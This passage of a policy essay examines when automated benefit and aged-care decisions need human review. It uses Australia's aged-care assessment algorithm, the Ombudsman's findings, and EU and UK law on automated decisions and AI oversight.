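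Thresholds don't remove the problem either. If the office allows at most five mistakes of each kind per 100 claims, neither the software nor the caseworker meets that limit. The office might try having caseworkers review only the refusals, but somebody would still have to choose the limit of five.

A system that hands hard choices to people, as Chang proposes, would need a different rule, because a choice between values can be hard even when every prediction is certain. Under the ordinary rule, the software may learn to decide such cases without sending them to a person. Suppose caseworkers pay some people who are slightly over the income limit because an illness has raised their costs. If the office's records count these payments as mistakes, the caseworkers will seem less accurate on claims of this kind, and the software will send them fewer. The office can prevent this by having someone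 decide which of those payments were really mistakes before the software learns from them.

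## When a person must decide

Caseworkers can correct a benefits system only if they are allowed to change its results. In Australia, an algorithm sets how much government-funded care each older person gets at home. Since November 2025, the assessors who work out how much help each person needs have mostly been unable to change the algorithm's result, even when they think it is wrong.

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about a person's health, mobility and circumstances. It applies rules to the assessor's answers and either assigns the person a funding level or classifies them as ineligible. It doesn't search for the best way to share out the care budget. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

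### The case for a binding result

The health department explained its reasons in internal papers later released under freedom-of-information law, including Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2026). The algorithm first assesses what a person can do for themselves, then how well their existing help covers the rest. It also adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complicated than another's. The Aged Care Rules 2025 explain how abilities and existing help affect the result, but omit the regression equations (formulas fitted to data) used to account for the compounding factors.

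One reason for ending overrides was legal. An official called a delegate makes each funding decision and must follow the rules, which list the criteria for every level in section 81-10. The department concluded that delegates therefore had no power to approve a different level of ongoing home support. Assessors can't move someone from level 3 to level 4, but they can still depart from the algorithm to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care.

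The department also wanted people with similar needs to get the same funding. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it has described standardisation as a way to share limited money consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because if two assessors would give the same woman different funding levels, her care depends on which one assesses her. When money is limited, a generous assessor also leaves less for everyone else.

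The department had less evidence that the algorithm was ready to make the final decision. It had collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 pilot and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry's review, released with Blackwood's email, did not examine whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants based their opinion partly on the department's option of keeping one, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding.

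The department says it later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. But Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that officials told a Senate hearing nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. Both statements can be true if the earlier work tested the questions and older versions of the algorithm.

### Complaints and reviews

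Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Some of the best-known complaints concern motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. Scarr's *Senate Speech* raised one such case and growing concern that assessors could not override the algorithm. The tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases, and in June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them.

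People can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. Liao counts 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June, the department had closed 606 of them.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The department changed or set aside the decision | 132 |
| The department confirmed the decision | 92 |
| The person withdrew the request | 215 |
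| The request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not listed | 65 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent. The share of all results that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review, although some frail people with good grounds probably never ask. The figures also don't separate mistakes in the assessor's answers from faults in the algorithm.

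### The Ombudsman and Parliament

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, published the results of that probe on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes reports the main findings:

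- The department had administered the system unreasonably.
- Assessors had no legal authority to replace the algorithm's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate.
- Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result.
- The department had not followed two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which automated calculations produced welfare debts that many people did not owe. One called for a way to seek review, explanations in plain language and published algorithms, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

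The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. But experts would need to see the equations to check them. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use this information to reproduce people's results.

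The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received wrong results, so the report is strong evidence about the fairness of the process but weak evidence about the algorithm's accuracy. The report recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

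The Senate had already voted for a similar law on 2 July, with only the governing Labor Party against. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that underestimates a person's needs or priority. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister, Sam Rae, put the cost at $6 billion to $11 billion and expected waits to grow by about five months. Egan describes these figures as unsubstantiated. But the concern behind them is reasonable, because an override that can only raise people's funding will either increase spending or make others wait longer.

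*Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* (Wallace, 2026) welcomed the Senate vote on 10 July, but the bill still had to pass the House of Representatives. In August the Senate went further and backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The bill had not changed the law by the time the Ombudsman reported in October.

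In November, an Australian Senate committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the aged care algorithm. The committee found that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospitals or care homes too early, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil adds that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

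The government prefers a narrower remedy. In July, Rae proposed letting delegates refer unusual cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who would have discretion over the result. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority is due in the first half of the year.

### What European and British law require

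The dispute in Australia is about whether an official may change a result, while in Europe the first legal question is whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

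The three exceptions allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a European country could have a system like Australia's only if it showed a substantial public interest or got each person's explicit consent.

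An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a person pass on the computer's answer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, while the banks decided who got a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not owe applicants the protections that apply to a decision, and the bank might not know how the score had been calculated.

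Britain has moved from a general restriction towards safeguards. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must:

- tell the person about the decision
- let them make representations
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, including health data. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

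Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The requirement applies to AI that helps public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits, among other uses.

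An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply to the uses listed in the Act, including benefits, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Some older software may be exempt because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, an exclusion the GDPR does not have.

### What makes involvement meaningful

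Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Australian delegate's role shows why requiring a person's signature isn't enough. No funding decision takes effect until a delegate acts, so the delegate is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But if the delegate has to approve whatever level the algorithm produces, the algorithm has made the decision. Delegates can send an assessment back if they find an error in it, but this doesn't help when every answer is correct and the result is still unsuitable.

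The person deciding needs time as much as formal authority. A caseworker who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, hardly enough to open a file. Pressure from managers can also make that authority useless. The Australian department planned to monitor how often assessors used the remaining overrides, and to raise any that broke its guidance when managing contracts with the assessors' employers. It promised to be supportive and had good reason to watch for misuse, but an assessor might still avoid a justified override that could cause trouble for their employer.

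A low override rate could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything. An agency can find out which by adding cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

### Six criteria for human decision

The law sets out when an organisation must offer human involvement, but gives less guidance on which cases need a person first. Six criteria can help an organisation decide.

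| Criterion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The winner changes within the range of accepted weights | Chang's proposal that machines hand over hard choices, and Eckersley's that they ask when uncertain |
| No option meets every threshold | Follows from Simon's account of satisficing |
| A relevant fact lies outside the inputs | The hotline study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, and British administrative law |
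| The harm is grave or irreversible | The focus on significant effects in the GDPR, and the argument about expected loss |
| The affected person is owed reasons and a challenge | The GDPR, the UK GDPR and the Robodebt inquiry |
| The reviewer has the information, time and authority to do better | The 2018 EU guidelines, and the studies of human reviewers |

The first two criteria are tests that software can run on itself. The table applies them to the council's four plans.

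| Rule the council has adopted | Result | Does a person need to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on North between 0.4 and 0.6 | A or B wins, depending on the weight | Yes |
| Weight on North between 0.55 and 0.6 | A always wins | No |
| Minimum of 40 in each neighbourhood | C and D pass, and C dominates D | No |
| Minimum of 52 in each neighbourhood | No plan passes | Yes |

Every row has the same scores, so whether the choice counts as hard depends on the rule people chose beforehand. A council could make almost any decision look routine by narrowing the range of weights. If it made the range very wide, it could refer more cases than anyone has time to consider.

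When the winning plan changes with the weight, the software should show councillors every plan that remains unranked, including C. If it showed only the plans that could win, councillors would have to choose one that leaves a neighbourhood with a score of 10.

When no plan meets the minimums, the case has to go to somebody who can change the minimums or find more money. A caseworker usually can't do either. The software can still report how far each plan falls short in each neighbourhood. But unless somebody has given it a rule for shortfalls, it can't determine whether the council should break its promise to both neighbourhoods slightly or to one badly.

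### Facts that the system does not ask about

A system can't use a fact it never receives to decide that a case should go to a person. If no question covers how fast a disease progresses, two people with the same abilities today will get the same result, even if one will soon be unable to stand. Somebody who meets the applicant has to notice the difference and be able to act on it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, who heard the calls themselves, were well placed to do this.

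Senior British judges addressed a similar problem in 1970, in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*. The government could choose whether to pay grants for industrial equipment, but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The court allowed officials to follow a rule this precise, as long as they would listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because officials had considered its arguments.

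This principle applies where the law gives officials discretion. The department reads the rules as giving Australian delegates none, because they fix the criteria for each funding level. Officials can't usefully listen to something new if they have no power to act on it. In its prepared answers for assessors, the department answered a question about hardship by listing the three things the algorithm considers, which don't include hardship.

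If an assessor wrongly records that a man can climb stairs, correcting the answer and running the algorithm again may be enough. But if the form has no place for a relevant fact, the only honest remedy is to change the result or the form.

### Grave and irreversible harm

When an error would cause grave harm, a review is worthwhile even if the reviewer is only slightly more accurate than the software. Under the rule for learning to defer, if an error causes a loss of £100, a review that costs £5 is worthwhile only when the reviewer's error rate is more than 5 percentage points lower than the software's. If an error causes a loss of £10,000, a difference of more than 0.05 percentage points is enough.

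By the same rule, if the reviewer makes more mistakes than the software, review becomes a worse choice as the possible harm grows. With a loss of £10,000, a reviewer whose error rate is one percentage point higher adds £100 to the expected loss of each case, on top of the £5. Even when a life is at stake, a person should not always decide, because patients also have an interest in the decision being right. If people do worse than the software, the money might be better spent on testing the software, collecting more evidence or getting a specialist's opinion.

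Irreversible harm is mainly a reason to involve a person earlier. If an office wrongly refuses someone money for a month, a later payment can make up for much of the harm, but it can't easily restore a home that an older person has given up to move into care. When harm is this hard to undo, an appeal may come too late, so a reviewer should see the decision before it takes effect. An agency could let its software approve help immediately but hold serious refusals for review. This costs less than reviewing every decision, though it leaves mistaken approvals in place.

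### Reasons and a challenge

People may deserve an explanation even when the result is correct. An explanation lets them check the facts, decide whether to appeal, and see that the agency has treated them like others in the same position. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had affected the result, and that a complicated formula alone would not be enough.

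Software can often provide the reasons for a decision. A rules-based system could show an applicant that she missed the next funding level because she can wash and dress without help. That explanation may be more accurate than a caseworker's, since people don't always know why they reached a decision. The department could give such explanations for the parts of the algorithm that the Aged Care Rules describe, and publishing the regression equations would help explain the rest.

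A challenge is harder to automate. The applicant may say that the question about washing did not cover her situation, because she can wash only on good days. Somebody has to understand her objection, decide whether it matters and change the result if it does. Rerunning the algorithm on the same answers would not be a real review.

The same standard should apply to the planned Australian route. If it follows Rae's proposal, the System Governor will have the authority to change a result but won't have met the applicant, and will depend on a delegate to refer the case. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called an earlier version of the escalation process "a sensible approach". He also wanted clearer ways to appeal and a role for independent advocates, who could help people whose delegate had missed the problem.

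### Volume, inconsistency and bias

An agency should choose which cases to refer to a person instead of asking somebody to sign everything, because there may be too many decisions for people to review. As an illustration, spending half an hour on each of 200,000 assessments a year would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 full-time staff. If the criteria for referral selected 5 per cent of cases, about three people could review them.

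The objection is weaker for aged care, because a trained assessor already speaks to every applicant. Letting that assessor propose a different level would add little work in most cases. The larger cost would come from higher funding levels, which Parliament can debate directly as part of the care budget.

A stronger objection is that overrides make decisions inconsistent. Some assessors would override the algorithm often and others hardly ever, and applicants with confident relatives might do better than those who live alone. An agency can limit this by asking for written reasons, having a second person approve each override, and comparing override rates between assessors. But a ban on overrides doesn't make assessments fully consistent, because two assessors can answer the same question differently. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can also go back and describe the person's needs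 in stronger terms, which hides a disagreement that an override would have left on record.

Reviewers may also be prejudiced, as the longer sentences for Black defendants in Virginia suggest. This is a good reason to monitor their decisions by group and to withdraw a power that they misuse. Uniform rules can also be unfair if the questions capture some people's needs less well than others'. The department does not allow overrides for First Nations people, but tells assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests. Whether this is enough depends on how well those tests capture people's needs, which comparing results between groups would help to show.

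### Judgements that belong in the rules

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that people should use their judgement when they write the rules. On this view, the council should debate the weight on North once, in public, and then apply it to everybody. If each official chose a different weight, residents couldn't know what to expect or whom to hold responsible. Elected politicians also have a better claim than an assessor visiting someone's home to decide how much care a country can afford.

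Before overriding an automated decision, a reviewer can ask whether they would want the same result in every similar case. For example, if a care assessor thinks that nobody at level 3 gets enough help with meals, the help set for that level is too low, and an override for one client would be unfair to the rest. An override makes more sense if the assessor has met one person whose combination of illnesses fits none of the questions.

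Changing the rules can also help more people than overriding individual decisions. Suppose the tool underestimates the needs of 600 people because its questions don't cover their illness. If assessors noticed the problem in 60 per cent of these cases, overrides would help 360 people and leave 240 with too little care. Adding a good question about the illness could help all 600, and they would no longer have to depend on an assessor who is willing to override the tool.

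Somebody has to discover what the tool is missing, and changing a national system takes time. The government announced its pathway for motor neurone disease seven months after the tool became mandatory. A person whose condition was deteriorating quickly could not wait that long for a better rule. An override would have let an assessor help that person straight away, and the department could have learned sooner from the recorded reason that its questions were incomplete.
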